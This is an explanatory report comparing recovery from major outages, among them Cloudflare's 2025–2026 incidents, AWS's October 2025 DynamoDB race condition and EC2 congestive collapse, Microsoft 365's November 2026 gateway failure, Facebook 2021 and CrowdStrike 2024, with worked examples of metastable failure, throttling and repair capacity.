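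The operator also has to monitor the right measurements. In November, Cloudflare's older proxy returned no errors while it gave real visitors a bot score of zero, so a rollout that monitored only error rates would have gone ahead on that proxy. The staging itself can also fail. Google Cloud attributed slow management of virtual machines in two US regions to the "unplanned rapid rollout" of a change that it controlled with a feature flag. When a bad configuration of the safety filter for its Gemini AI models caused errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes in February 2026, Google Cloud (2026) rolled it back and promised mandatory checks during rollouts.

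### Cloudflare's programme and its results

After the December outage, Cloudflare gave priority to a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small", stopping other work where necessary. Cloudflare planned to introduce configuration changes in stages, make each part of the network cope when another fails, and give engineers emergency access to their tools. It aimed to finish most of this by the end of March 2026.

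On 20 February 2026, a change made under the programme caused another outage. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, and Cloudflare announces to other networks that it will receive traffic for them. Without the announcement, nobody can reach the customer's services. Staff had been removing prefixes by hand at customers' request, which Cloudflare considered risky, so it wrote an automatic task to do it. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the task was supposed to request only the prefixes waiting for deletion but left a value empty. The server handled this as a request for all prefixes, and the task began deleting them.

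The damage was limited because the task worked through the list gradually. It started at 17:56 UTC, and when an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later, it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 customer prefixes (25%). At that pace, withdrawing them all would have taken more than three hours. But Cloudflare had not planned the slow pace as a safety measure with automatic checks, and it took 17 minutes to start looking into the failures.

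Recovery was much slower than in December, when engineers only had to restore one value, because the February task had deleted records. Many customers could announce their prefixes again themselves through the dashboard, and from 19:19 Cloudflare told them how, so for them the repair was not entirely central. About 300 prefixes had also lost the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's products. Engineers had to restore these settings and send them to every machine, which took until 23:03. Tuber and Trumic put the incident at 6 hours and 7 minutes, although their timeline runs from 17:56 to 23:03, which is an hour less. Cloudflare was building a snapshot system that would have let it return quickly to an earlier state, but the system wasn't in use yet.

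Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out that work intended to improve reliability contributed to the failure. That is a fair warning about any large safety programme, since it changes many parts of a running system in a short time. The failure doesn't count against staged rollout itself, because Cloudflare had not finished building the safeguards for this system.

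Cloudflare announced on 1 May 2026, in *Code Orange* (2026), that it had completed the programme. Its main new tool, Snapstone, packages a configuration change, releases it step by step, monitors the effects and reverses it automatically if something goes wrong. Teams can use it for a data file like the one in November or a setting like the one in December. Where possible, the network now keeps the last good configuration when it receives one it cannot read. Cloudflare has also begun to run separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. Updates to Workers, its service for running customers' programs, go first to the copy for non-paying customers. The company started more than 50 such rollouts in one week, so staging updates has not stopped it from making them often.

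To speed up repairs, Cloudflare gave staff backup ways to access 18 important internal services. On 7 April 2026, more than 200 people practised using them in a drill for the whole engineering organisation. Cloudflare also wrote rules for programmers based on lessons from the two outages, and AI tools check all proposed code against them.

Cloudflare says this work would have prevented both the November and the December outage. The claim is convincing for November, since a proxy that keeps the old file when it cannot read the new one would have kept serving traffic. But the company gives no figures for outages or recovery times before and after the programme, and nobody outside it has tested the result. Cloudflare also claims staged rollout only for its own internal changes, and only "in most cases". In December 2025 a change by a customer still spread around the world in seconds, and a customer's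 change set off the Fastly outage.

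## Why services stay down after the cause is known

Fastly's services began to recover nine minutes after its engineers found the bad configuration, but in other outages customers wait many hours after that point. Amazon's engineers found the cause of the October 2025 DynamoDB outage in 50 minutes, but the event lasted 14 hours and 32 minutes. Most of the extra time was due to overload, as queued work swamped systems that had just come back online. Microsoft had the same problem in November 2026 and also had to repair its servers in large groups. In 2021, Facebook's engineers lost access to the tools they would normally have used for the repair.

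### Two updaters and an empty address record

A program that uses DynamoDB in Northern Virginia first looks up the database's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. For DynamoDB, DNS returns the addresses of load balancers, which spread requests over many servers. Amazon constantly adds and removes load balancers, so it uses software to keep the DNS records up to date.

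AWS divides this work between two components. The Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers for each address and how much traffic each should get. An Enactor applies the plan to the DNS records. Three Enactors run independently in different availability zones, so updates continue if one fails. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

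On the night of 19 October, one Enactor was unusually slow. It made its check when plan 100 was the newest (the plan numbers here are invented), but it was still applying that plan after the Planner had written many more. A second Enactor quickly applied plan 150 to every address and began deleting much older plans. Meanwhile, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaced plan 150 with plan 100. The second Enactor then deleted plan 100 as obsolete, which removed every address from the record.

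This kind of defect is called a race condition because the result depends on which of two processes acts first. It had stayed hidden until the delays put events in the wrong order. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying a newer plan, so engineers had to repair the record by hand.

| Time (PDT) | Event | Time since onset |
|---|---|---|
| 23:48 | The address record becomes empty | 0 |
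| 00:38 | Engineers identify DynamoDB's DNS records as the source | 0 h 50 min |
| 02:25 | Engineers finish restoring the records | 2 h 37 min |
| 04:14 | Engineers limit new work and begin restarting the server managers | 4 h 26 min |
| 05:28 | The managers are in contact with all servers again | 5 h 40 min |
| 09:36 | Engineers turn off automatic failover for load balancers | 9 h 48 min |
| 10:36 | Network configuration reaches new machines at normal speed | 10 h 48 min |
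| 13:50 | New virtual machines start normally, without special limits | 14 h 02 min |
| 14:20 | The event ends | 14 h 32 min |

Restoring the records took 107 minutes after the diagnosis. Part of the delay came from Amazon's dependence on DynamoDB. By 1:15, temporary measures had reconnected some internal services and repaired tools the engineers needed to continue. AWS does not describe what they did in the next 70 minutes. Customers' computers had also temporarily stored the empty answer, so some could not connect until 2:40.

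Recovery took 11 hours and 55 minutes, from 2:25 to 14:20, or 82% of the event. Finding the cause instantly would have saved Amazon at most 50 minutes.

### How the server managers collapsed

The longest-lasting damage was in EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines. Programs called DropletWorkflow Managers use leases to track the physical servers that run these machines. A lease is a temporary record that a manager is in contact with a server and can change what runs on it. To keep a lease, the manager must complete a check with the server every few minutes, and this check depends on DynamoDB.

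While the database was unreachable, the managers' leases on the servers gradually expired. Virtual machines already running continued to work, but EC2 does not place new ones on a server without a lease. Customers who asked for more machines therefore received an insufficient-capacity error, even though the servers were still there.

When DynamoDB came back, the managers started renewing leases across the whole region. There were so many servers that attempts timed out before they could finish, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. The managers kept working but made no progress, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

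Amazon had no established procedure for this situation. Its engineers tried several remedies, taking care not to cause further damage, and at 4:14 they found a combination that worked. By then the managers had been stuck for 1 hour and 49 minutes, although the database they needed was working. The engineers limited incoming work and restarted selected managers, which emptied the queues. All servers had leases again 74 minutes later.

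In 2017, S3's engineers restarted subsystems to rebuild them after they had lost too many servers. In October 2025, the managers' machines were intact, and the restart helped by discarding work that had become useless.

### Overloads that sustain themselves

Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this kind of failure "metastable" in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*. It begins when a trigger, such as a short outage or a burst of traffic, overloads a system. The overload then creates extra work or makes the system less efficient, and this "sustaining effect" keeps the system overloaded after the trigger has gone. The word "metastable" comes from physics, where it describes a state that persists even though a more stable one exists.

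Retries are a common reason a service stays down after the original fault is gone. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. If a request fails, the user's program sends it once more. During a brief outage every request fails, so the 700 requests become 1,400 attempts a second. That is more than the service can handle even after the outage ends, so its queue grows, answers arrive after the programs have stopped waiting, and the programs keep retrying. The service recovers only if the number of original requests falls below 500 a second, or if somebody stops the retries or adds capacity.

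Before the outage, this service was working normally with 30% of its capacity to spare. Bronson and colleagues call this state vulnerable, as opposed to stable, because the service could not recover from a large enough trigger at its current load. Operators often choose to run systems in this state because it uses the hardware more efficiently. Keeping the example service below 500 requests a second would leave more than half of its capacity unused.

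The paper argues that engineers should treat the sustaining effect as the root cause, because many triggers can lead to the same failure. Amazon's outage supports this view. The race condition made DynamoDB unreachable, but any database interruption long enough for the leases to expire could probably have caused the same collapse in EC2.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched public incident reports for metastable failures. They concluded that at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in the previous decade were of this kind. Retries sustained more than half of the failures they collected, and engineers ended more than half by reducing the load. The study relies on public reports, which mostly cover large outages, so smaller metastable failures may be more or less common.

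Microsoft had an outage of Outlook and other services on 25 November 2024. ThousandEyes (2024) observed from outside that the service failed intermittently in two main phases, and Microsoft attributed the problem to a change that caused a flood of retry requests. This was a metastable failure in the strict sense only if the retries would have continued without the change that started them, and Microsoft did not say in its brief explanation whether they would have.

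More recently, researchers have tried to find these weaknesses before they cause an outage. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting with simple mathematical models and simulations, which take little compute to run for many combinations of load and settings, and using the results to choose what to test on real systems. This could especially help with recovery procedures, because an operator can hardly overload a whole region on purpose to see whether it recovers.

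### Why letting in less work can finish it sooner

A queue of requests can get stuck after an outage. For example, if a service handles 50 requests a second and 100,000 are waiting, it needs 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes) to get through them, but each sender waits only 600 seconds for an answer before sending the request again.

In the first 600 seconds, the service answers 30,000 requests. The other 70,000 expire, and their senders add 70,000 new copies to the end of the queue. If the service cannot detect which requests have expired, it spends the next 1,400 seconds answering requests whose senders are no longer waiting. By the time it reaches the new copies, those have expired too. From then on, the service runs at full speed but completes no requests in time, and it never catches up on its own.

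If the engineers empty the queue and let in 25,000 requests at a time, the service finishes each batch in 500 seconds, before any request expires. Four batches take 2,000 seconds, and every sender gets an answer. The service is no faster than before, but it no longer spends time on expired requests. The largest safe batch is 30,000, the number of requests the service can handle within the timeout.

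New requests keep arriving during a recovery, which slows work on the backlog. Suppose a service can handle 50 requests per second and has a backlog of 100,000. If 40 new requests arrive every second, it can clear only 10 per second from the backlog and needs almost three hours to finish. If the engineers refuse half of the new requests, it needs about 56 minutes. Some customers therefore have to go without service for a while so that everyone can have it back sooner.

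Amazon's engineers used restarts to empty the queues and throttling, which means limiting the rate of new work, to keep them from filling again. Amazon has since promised to base the throttling in EC2's data distribution systems on the length of the queue. In the example, this would mean refusing new requests whenever 30,000 were already waiting.

### Each recovery overloaded the next system

Once the managers had their leases back at 5:28, EC2 began starting new virtual machines again. A new machine can't communicate until it receives a network configuration from a system called Network Manager. That system now had to distribute hours of delayed changes as well as configurations for the new machines. By 6:21 it was falling behind, so customers received machines that ran but had no working network connection. The backlog did not clear until 10:36. This was probably a slow recovery rather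 than a metastable failure, since AWS describes growing delays but no point at which progress stopped.

The late configurations then caused errors in another automatic system. Amazon's Network Load Balancer regularly checks the health of its own machines and the customers' servers behind them, and stops sending traffic to those that fail. Amazon was adding new machines to this checking system before their network configuration had arrived, so some checks failed even though the load balancers and servers were healthy. Later checks succeeded, and as the results alternated, the system repeatedly removed machines from DNS and put them back.

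The switching added to the checking system's load until its checks ran late. The delays triggered an automatic failover that took capacity in some availability zones out of use, and applications that needed this capacity returned connection errors. Amazon's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52. At 9:36 engineers turned off the automatic failover, which brought the healthy machines back into use and ended the errors. They turned the failover on again at 14:09, after EC2 had recovered.

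Removing unhealthy machines helps when a few fail, but when a fault in the checks makes many healthy machines look broken, it removes capacity that customers need. Amazon plans to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover, much as it limited its server-removal tool after the S3 outage.

Amazon might have avoided some of these errors by starting new machines more slowly until the network configurations had caught up. But customers had already waited hours to start machines, and further limits would have prolonged the wait. Even after the network had returned to normal, engineers lifted the limits on requests gradually, between 11:23 and 13:50.

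Some customers of Redshift, Amazon's service for analysing large amounts of data, waited much longer. Redshift replaces a machine when its security credentials expire. EC2 could not supply new machines, so some clusters got stuck halfway through the replacement and could not answer queries. They began receiving new machines at 14:46, and Amazon finished restoring them at 4:05 the next morning, more than 28 hours after the outage began and almost 14 hours after its official end.

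Amazon turned off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It is also building tests of lease recovery. These tests may be more valuable than the fix, because they prepare EC2 for any failure in which many leases expire.

### Microsoft 365 in November 2026

On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's business email service, lost access to their mailboxes. The outage officially lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, from 16:20 UTC that day to 16:10 the next (365Fanatic, *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, 2026). The failure was in a networking gateway rather than the email system itself. The gateway is a large group of servers that receive users' connections and pass them to Exchange and other Microsoft 365 services.

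The defect came from a fix Microsoft had written for these gateway servers. Microsoft began distributing the fix in July, in stages over several weeks, and saw no problems for more than three months. Microsoft (2026) describes the defect as specific to Exchange Online's configuration and absent from ordinary Windows installations.

The defect caused lock contention. A software lock lets only one task at a time use something, such as a shared list, while other tasks that need the lock queue for it. On the gateway servers, the queues grew under heavy load until the servers ran out of processing power and memory and stopped responding. The problem was worse on newer servers because they have more processor cores, so more tasks could run at once and compete for the lock. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, Microsoft had concentrated its load tests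 on weaker machines with fewer cores. Its staged rollout had not exposed the defect either, because the load was never high enough.

Three conditions came together on 12 November. At 1:07 UTC, a routing problem in the eastern United States caused timeouts in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service. Teams automatically moved to another gateway, which also serves Exchange Online. Clubic's *Après la panne d'Outlook* reports that all Teams traffic worldwide moved, although the routing problem affected only one area. Almost 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service. About 15 hours after the move, North American traffic reached its daily peak.

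Microsoft changed its explanation for the missing 14% of capacity. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reported that Charles Lamanna, the executive vice-president responsible for Copilot, agents and platform, first blamed an unrelated issue from the previous day. Microsoft's final report attributes the loss to planned maintenance, and IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* adds that Microsoft was installing the latest version of the service at the time. The final report is the better source because it replaced the preliminary one. According to both versions, the gateway could have managed without this capacity if not for the defect.

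When servers stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic management sent their users to other servers. If traffic is evenly spread, losing 14% of servers gives each remaining server about 16% more traffic. With 80% missing, each would have to carry five times its normal traffic. As more servers reached the load at which the defect appeared, they failed too, and their traffic moved to the servers that were left. When North America ran out of capacity, the traffic went to other regions and overloaded servers there.

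The gateway is divided into thousands of separate units, grouped into regions, which should have contained the failure. Lamanna wrote that the division did not work "due to a separate issue", which he did not describe. Separate units give little protection if traffic from a failed unit can overload its neighbours. Cells have the same weakness unless each one refuses traffic beyond its own limit.

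Accounts differ on how much of the gateway failed. Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage* quotes Lamanna at length as writing that more than 80% of servers were unresponsive at the worst point, and the quotations don't limit that figure to any region. IBTimes UK and El Cronista (2026), which both summarise the final report, apply it to North America alone. The North American figure is more likely to be correct because it comes from the later and more detailed report. If so, the worldwide share is unknown.

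### Three hours to see that servers were missing

Engineers received a high-priority alert at 16:20, but it took them until 19:20 to work out why the load was so high. According to Microsoft's preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*, the load came from many missing servers and not from an overall increase in traffic. The two are easy to confuse because the traffic to each server doubles whether there are twice as many users or half as many servers.

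The engineers also had trouble sharing what they knew. Amanda Silver, the vice-president in charge of the core Microsoft 365 systems, called the response a "fog of war" in an internal memo. Staff exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats, and the diagnostic data was spread across several tracking systems. Microsoft's early public statements reflected the confusion. According to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026), the company at first blamed an earlier upgrade of network capacity and a recent network change.

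Microsoft started applying the eventual remedy at 7:20 the next morning, 12 hours after its engineers realised that servers were missing. They spent some of that time identifying the July defect. Head Topics' *Microsoft November 12 Outage Caused by July Code Change and Failover Cascade* reports that engineers spent the night trying new health checks, restarts, traffic blocks and extra capacity. Restarted servers immediately received all the waiting traffic and failed again.

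By then, at least two of the conditions that had set off the failure were gone. The North American peak had passed, since 7:20 UTC is the middle of the night there. Teams had moved off the gateway, and its chats and meetings worked for most of the outage. Exchange Online, which has no second gateway, stayed down. A failure that outlasts its trigger fits the definition of a metastable failure, with waiting traffic as the sustaining effect here. The defect made the failure worse by lowering the load at which a server would fail.

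### Why an ordinary rollback did not work

By November, every version from the previous three months contained the July defect, including the one before the latest release. Going back to software from before July would have removed every change Microsoft had made to the gateway since then, possibly including security fixes. Other systems could also have come to depend on the newer version.

Lamanna wrote that Microsoft's feature flags could not quickly reverse the change either, because the defect was already several months old. Programmers often delete a flag once a new function has been running everywhere for some time, because old flags make software harder to maintain, and that may have happened here. Keeping flags longer would help with defects that appear late, but programmers would have more combinations of settings to test.

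Fastly's defect was also weeks old when it caused an outage, but Fastly could leave it in place and disable the one customer configuration that triggered it. Heavy traffic triggered Microsoft's defect, and Microsoft could remove that traffic only by turning users away. Its engineers therefore wrote an update that undid the July change and kept the later changes.

### Five steps for each server

Installing the update took longer than installing a normal one. El Cronista lists five steps for each server:

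1. Take the server out of service, so that it receives no traffic.
2. Restart it, because it has stopped responding.
3. Apply the update.
4. Restart it again.
5. Return it to service.

Without the first step, waiting traffic would have overwhelmed the server before engineers could update it. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026) explains that the second restart was needed to activate the update. Microsoft's automated recovery systems could not do this work because Microsoft had not designed them for so many servers failing at once.

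Engineers updated the servers in groups, some of which included more than half of a region. Smaller groups would probably have failed again, although updating so many servers at once seems to carry the risk that staged rollouts are meant to prevent. In an invented example, a region has 100 servers and needs 60 of them to carry the waiting traffic. If engineers return only 10, each receives six times the traffic it can handle, so they need to prepare 60 and return them together. The correction would have let each server handle more traffic, but still a limited amount.

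In a large group, servers that are ready have to wait for the rest, and a mistake in the update would affect more than half of a region. Microsoft could have used smaller groups if it had been able to admit only some of the waiting users at first, as Amazon did with its throttles. It is now working on this kind of load shedding.

The last group was back 8 hours and 50 minutes after the first update, and customers recovered at different times in between. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, noticed email arriving in his organisation's account again at around 10:00 UTC, so his outage lasted almost 18 hours instead of the official 23 hours and 50 minutes.

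| Period (UTC) | What the engineers were doing | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 16:20 to 19:20 | Working out that servers were missing | 3 h 00 min |
| 19:20 to 07:20 | Looking for the defect, trying other remedies and preparing the update | 12 h 00 min |
| 07:20 to 16:10 | Updating servers in groups | 8 h 50 min |

This was still a single-point repair, but it was slow even though Microsoft controlled every server. Work on the server groups alone took longer than the whole S3 outage of 2017.

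### Mail that was about to expire

Microsoft's email system normally tries to deliver a message for 24 hours, then stops and notifies the sender. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, so when the gateway recovered, a whole day's mail was in the queue and messages from the first minutes of the outage would have had only ten minutes left. Microsoft extended the limit to 48 hours. It finished clearing the backlog and declared the incident resolved at 4:15 UTC on 14 November, about 36 hours after the outage began.

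As far as Microsoft knows, the extension saved all business mail. Microsoft began its final report by stating that no email at all had been lost, but Clubic found an exception a few pages later. Some delayed messages to private Outlook.com mailboxes that had been inactive for more than 30 days had expired. The senders received a notice, but Microsoft did not say how many messages expired.

The outage also weakened email security. Microsoft normally removes malicious emails from inboxes if it identifies them after delivery, but the service that does this lacked current threat information and acted later than usual.

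### What Microsoft plans to change

By the end of 2026, Microsoft wants to move Teams traffic only in the affected region when a routing problem occurs, according to Clubic. It plans to divide the gateway servers in the first quarter of 2027 into groups reserved for particular services, which would stop Teams traffic from taking capacity from Exchange. Reserved groups are less efficient because one service cannot use another's idle servers, but this sharing was also how the trouble in Teams reached Exchange.

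Microsoft has also set a target of resolving future incidents worldwide within an hour. This is very ambitious, given that its engineers took three hours to discover that servers were missing. Jason Henderson, president of the core Microsoft 365 division, has a related goal of getting urgent security fixes safely to all servers within an hour. He acknowledged that Microsoft was not yet meeting this goal. In a separate incident, an urgent fix had taken five to six days to reach the whole world.

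A faster system for distributing fixes would shorten the last of the three periods in the table, but it could also spread a bad change faster, as Cloudflare's did in December 2025. Better monitoring of how many servers are working would not carry that risk and could have saved much of the first three hours.

### When engineers cannot reach their tools

The third obstacle is that repair tools often run on the systems they are meant to repair. The best-known case is Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021, which the company's Santosh Janardhan described the next day in *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021).

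During routine maintenance, staff issued a command to assess the capacity of Facebook's backbone, the network that links its data centres. A bug kept Facebook's audit tool from blocking the command, which disconnected all the data centres from each other. Facebook's DNS servers are programmed to withdraw from the internet if they cannot reach the data centres, since this usually means that their own connection is faulty. They all lost contact and withdrew together. The DNS servers were still running, but nobody on the internet could find them, so nobody could find Facebook.

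Facebook's engineers could not connect to the data centres remotely because both the main network and the separate emergency network were down. Many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate also depended on DNS. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where security slowed them down because the buildings are hard to enter and the routers inside were designed to be hard to modify, even with physical access.

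Facebook could not turn everything on at once after it restored the backbone. A sudden return of traffic could have caused new crashes. It could also have endangered electrical systems, because power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts. Engineers therefore brought services back gradually, which they had practised in Facebook's "storm" drills by taking a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. No drill had simulated the loss of the entire backbone. The outage lasted about six hours.

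Janardhan defended the strict security because he thought better protection every day was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. This is reasonable for the buildings and routers, since an easy way in for engineers may also be an easy way in for attackers. But it does not justify an emergency network that fails together with the main one, because an operator can keep both networks equally secure without making them depend on the same equipment.

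Tools can also fail because the fault has damaged the data they rely on. In September 2020, a defect in Microsoft's system for staged releases sent an update for its login service, Azure Active Directory, to all customers at once instead of to an internal test group. ZDNet's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage* reports that Microsoft knew something was wrong within five minutes. An automatic rollback failed because the defect had corrupted the release system's records. Engineers had to bypass the system and change the service's configuration by hand, finishing about two and a half hours after the outage began. The last affected parts took more than two further hours to recover.

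Customers also lost access to status updates and support. Microsoft published its updates on administration pages that required a login, so many people who could not log in could not read them. During Amazon's outage in October 2025, customers could not open support cases for almost three hours. Amazon's support centre had moved to another region as planned, but a system that supplies account information returned invalid data, which caused the support centre to block legitimate customers. Amazon had set up the support centre to bypass that system if it stopped responding, but not if it returned invalid data.

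## How recovery times compare with machine-by-machine repair

The central repairs described so far took between 25 minutes and almost 24 hours. Times in the table count from the start of the outage. "First broad recovery" is when a large part of the service was working again, or a large share of its users could use it again. A cell is empty where the operator gave no time.

| Outage | Detection | Diagnosis | First broad recovery | Full recovery |
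|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3, February 2017 | | at most 1 h 58 min | 2 h 49 min | 4 h 17 min |
| Azure Active Directory, September 2020 | within 5 min | | about 2 h 30 min | over 4 h 30 min |
| Fastly, June 2021 | 1 min | 40 min | 49 min | 2 h 48 min |
| Facebook, October 2021 | | | | about 6 h |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | 2 min | 10 min | 40 min | up to 2 h 40 min |
| AWS (DynamoDB and EC2), October 2025 | | 50 min | 2 h 37 min | 14 h 32 min |
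| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 3 min | 2 h 09 min | 3 h 02 min | 5 h 38 min |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | 3 min | at most 24 min | 25 min | 25 min |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | 17 min | at most 50 min | | 5 h 07 min |
| Azure gateways, September 2026 | 13 min | 3 h 25 min | | 5 h 45 min |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | at once | | | 23 h 50 min |

In all eight cases where operators gave a detection time, they noticed the failure within 17 minutes, probably because it was so large. Diagnosis times varied much more. In the four outages with exact times for both detection and diagnosis, diagnosis took between 5% (Google) and 56% (the Azure gateways) of the time to full recovery. The share also depends on how recovery is defined. At Fastly, diagnosis took 23% of the time to full recovery but 80% of the time to first broad recovery.

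### CrowdStrike's faulty update

Customers of the security company CrowdStrike install a program called the Falcon sensor on each of their computers. CrowdStrike regularly sends the sensor small configuration files, called channel files, that describe new kinds of suspicious behaviour. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed Windows computers around the world.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the defect had been in the sensor since February. The definition of a new function for monitoring how programs exchange data listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The first channel files for this function accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never had to read it. The file of 19 July required a specific value, so the sensor tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. An automatic check had passed the file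 because the check relied on the definition with 21 inputs.

At CrowdStrike, as at Fastly, a later configuration triggered a latent defect. CrowdStrike's safeguards had the same gap as Cloudflare's. It released new versions of the sensor in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but it sent channel files to all customers at once.

CrowdStrike released the bad file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it with a good version at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Computers that were switched off or offline during those 78 minutes never received the bad file, and Mac and Linux machines were not affected. Of the seven central outages with a recorded time for first broad recovery, four took longer than 78 minutes to reach that point.

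Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but did not explain how the company arrived at the figure. Microsoft cannot simply have counted crash reports, because it collects only a sample of them, and only from customers who agree to send them, according to its *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024).

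### Why withdrawing the file did not help crashed machines

Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Security companies put software there because from there it can observe the whole system and is hard for an attacker to switch off. When an ordinary program fails, Windows can close it and carry on, but an error in the kernel stops the whole computer because, as Microsoft points out, kernel code cannot fail and restart in this way.

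CrowdStrike's kernel software also loads early when a computer starts, so that it can catch malicious programs that do the same. A crashed computer therefore reloaded the software when it restarted, read the bad file again and usually crashed again. CrowdStrike's servers had the good file, but the computer had to stay online long enough to download it.

Some computers downloaded the replacement file before they could crash again. CrowdStrike's notice *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024), published three minutes after the company replaced the file, advised customers to restart each machine so that it might fetch the new version. It strongly recommended a network cable instead of Wi-Fi because a wired computer gets online considerably faster. A few seconds during start-up could therefore determine whether a machine recovered by itself.

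For the rest, somebody had to do the following:

1. Start the computer in safe mode or in the Windows recovery environment, which load only a minimum of software.
2. Find the CrowdStrike folder and delete the bad channel file.
3. Shut the computer down completely and start it again.

Many companies encrypt their disks with BitLocker, a Windows feature that protects data on stolen computers. On these machines the technician might also need a recovery key, a different one for each computer.

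Microsoft (2024) published a tool that ran most of the repair steps from a USB stick. It offered two methods. One needed no administrator account but might require the recovery key. The other could often avoid the key but required an administrator to log in and run the repair. Some computers could not use USB sticks, for instance because the owner's security rules blocked them. Technicians could start those computers over the local network from a specially prepared machine. If that also failed, they might have to reinstall the operating system.

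Owners of virtual servers in the cloud could repair them without a visit. They could detach a crashed server's disk, attach it to a working server, delete the file and move the disk back. They could also restore a copy of the disk from before 04:09, losing whatever the server had written since. Each server still needed its own repair, but the owner could reach its disk through the cloud provider's control plane while the server was down.

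Microsoft assigned more than 5,000 support engineers to work around the clock (Microsoft, 2024). CrowdStrike sent staff to customers and published a video showing remote employees how to repair their own laptops. On 22 July it introduced automated repair techniques. By 23 July it had added the bad file to a list of known threats for most customers, which could rescue machines that kept crashing but had a strong network connection.

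### How many machines were back, and when

| Time (UTC) | Status | Time since release |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July, 04:09 | CrowdStrike releases the bad file | 0 |
| 19 July, 05:27 | CrowdStrike replaces it | 1 h 18 min |
| 25 July, 00:00 | More than 97% of Windows sensors are online | 5 days 20 h |
| 30 July, 00:00 | About 99% of Windows sensors are online | 10 days 20 h |

The percentages compare the number of sensors online with the number before the update. They cover all Windows computers with CrowdStrike's software, including many that never crashed, so they are not shares of the crashed machines. CrowdStrike did not publish the total number alongside them. If it was 30 million (an invented figure), 3% would be 900,000 machines, and about 89% of the 8.5 million that crashed could have been back by 25 July. If it was 60 million, up to 1.8 million machines were still offline, and the share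 that had recovered could have been as low as 79%.

The number of sensors online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the figure for 30 July is close to normal, but it cannot show when the last crashed machine recovered. On 6 August, CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, was still addressing customers whose systems were down.

Replacing the file only mitigated the problem, because the sensor still supplied 20 values where its definition listed 21. CrowdStrike corrected the number of values and added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. It planned to make this permanent fix generally available by 9 August, three weeks after the crash.

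### Fifty technicians and 10,000 machines

A simple calculation shows why a correction that was ready in 78 minutes took days to have its full effect. Suppose an organisation loses 10,000 computers, a correction is ready after 80 minutes, and each computer needs 15 minutes of hands-on work from one of 50 technicians. Once the correction is ready, the repairs would take 50 hours of continuous work.

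Repairing 10,000 computers at 15 minutes each takes 2,500 hours of work, or 50 hours each for 50 people. If they work around the clock, the last computer is back after 51 hours and 20 minutes. If they work eight hours a day, they finish on the seventh day.

Suppose the same 10,000 people use a shared service instead, and its operator needs four hours to repair it. All of them can work again after four hours, when the technicians would have repaired only 500 local computers, or 5%. The first 50 people with local computers can work again sooner, after 95 minutes, but half of the 10,000 wait more than 26 hours.

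To finish within four hours, the organisation would need 1,000 technicians instead of 50. An instant correction would save only 80 minutes.

The organisation could also ask employees to repair their own computers, as CrowdStrike's video did. If all 10,000 started as soon as the correction was ready and took 15 minutes each, everyone would be back after 95 minutes, well before the users of the shared service. But employees with encrypted computers might need their recovery keys. If everyone had to call the help desk for a key, and each call took three minutes, 50 workers would need ten hours for the calls alone.

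### What makes a repair fast

The example favours central repair because it assumes the operator needs only four hours. Microsoft 365 was down for almost a day in November 2026, while CrowdStrike reports that many customers had systems running again within hours of the faulty update. Someone whose laptop a technician fixed on the first morning lost less time than most Exchange Online users.

Software on customers' own machines does not always need repair by hand either. Computers that were still running on 19 July received CrowdStrike's corrected channel file automatically. A company that can update its software remotely can correct millions of separate installations about as easily as Cloudflare can correct its own servers. The CrowdStrike defect and its correction were the same on every machine, so the need for manual repair depended on whether a machine could stay online long enough to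 receive the correction.

The speed of a repair therefore depends less on who owns the machines than on whether the repair channel (the route by which a correction reaches them) still works and whether the failure has left state to rebuild, such as deleted records, expired leases or a backlog of work.

| | Little state to rebuild | Much state to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Repair channel works | Cloudflare, December 2025 (25 min); computers that could fetch CrowdStrike's new file | Amazon S3, 2017 (4 h 17 min); Cloudflare, February 2026 (5 h 07 min); AWS, October 2025 (14 h 32 min) |
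| Repair channel broken or impaired | Facebook, 2021 (about 6 h); computers that kept crashing after CrowdStrike's update (hours to weeks) | Microsoft 365, November 2026 (23 h 50 min) |

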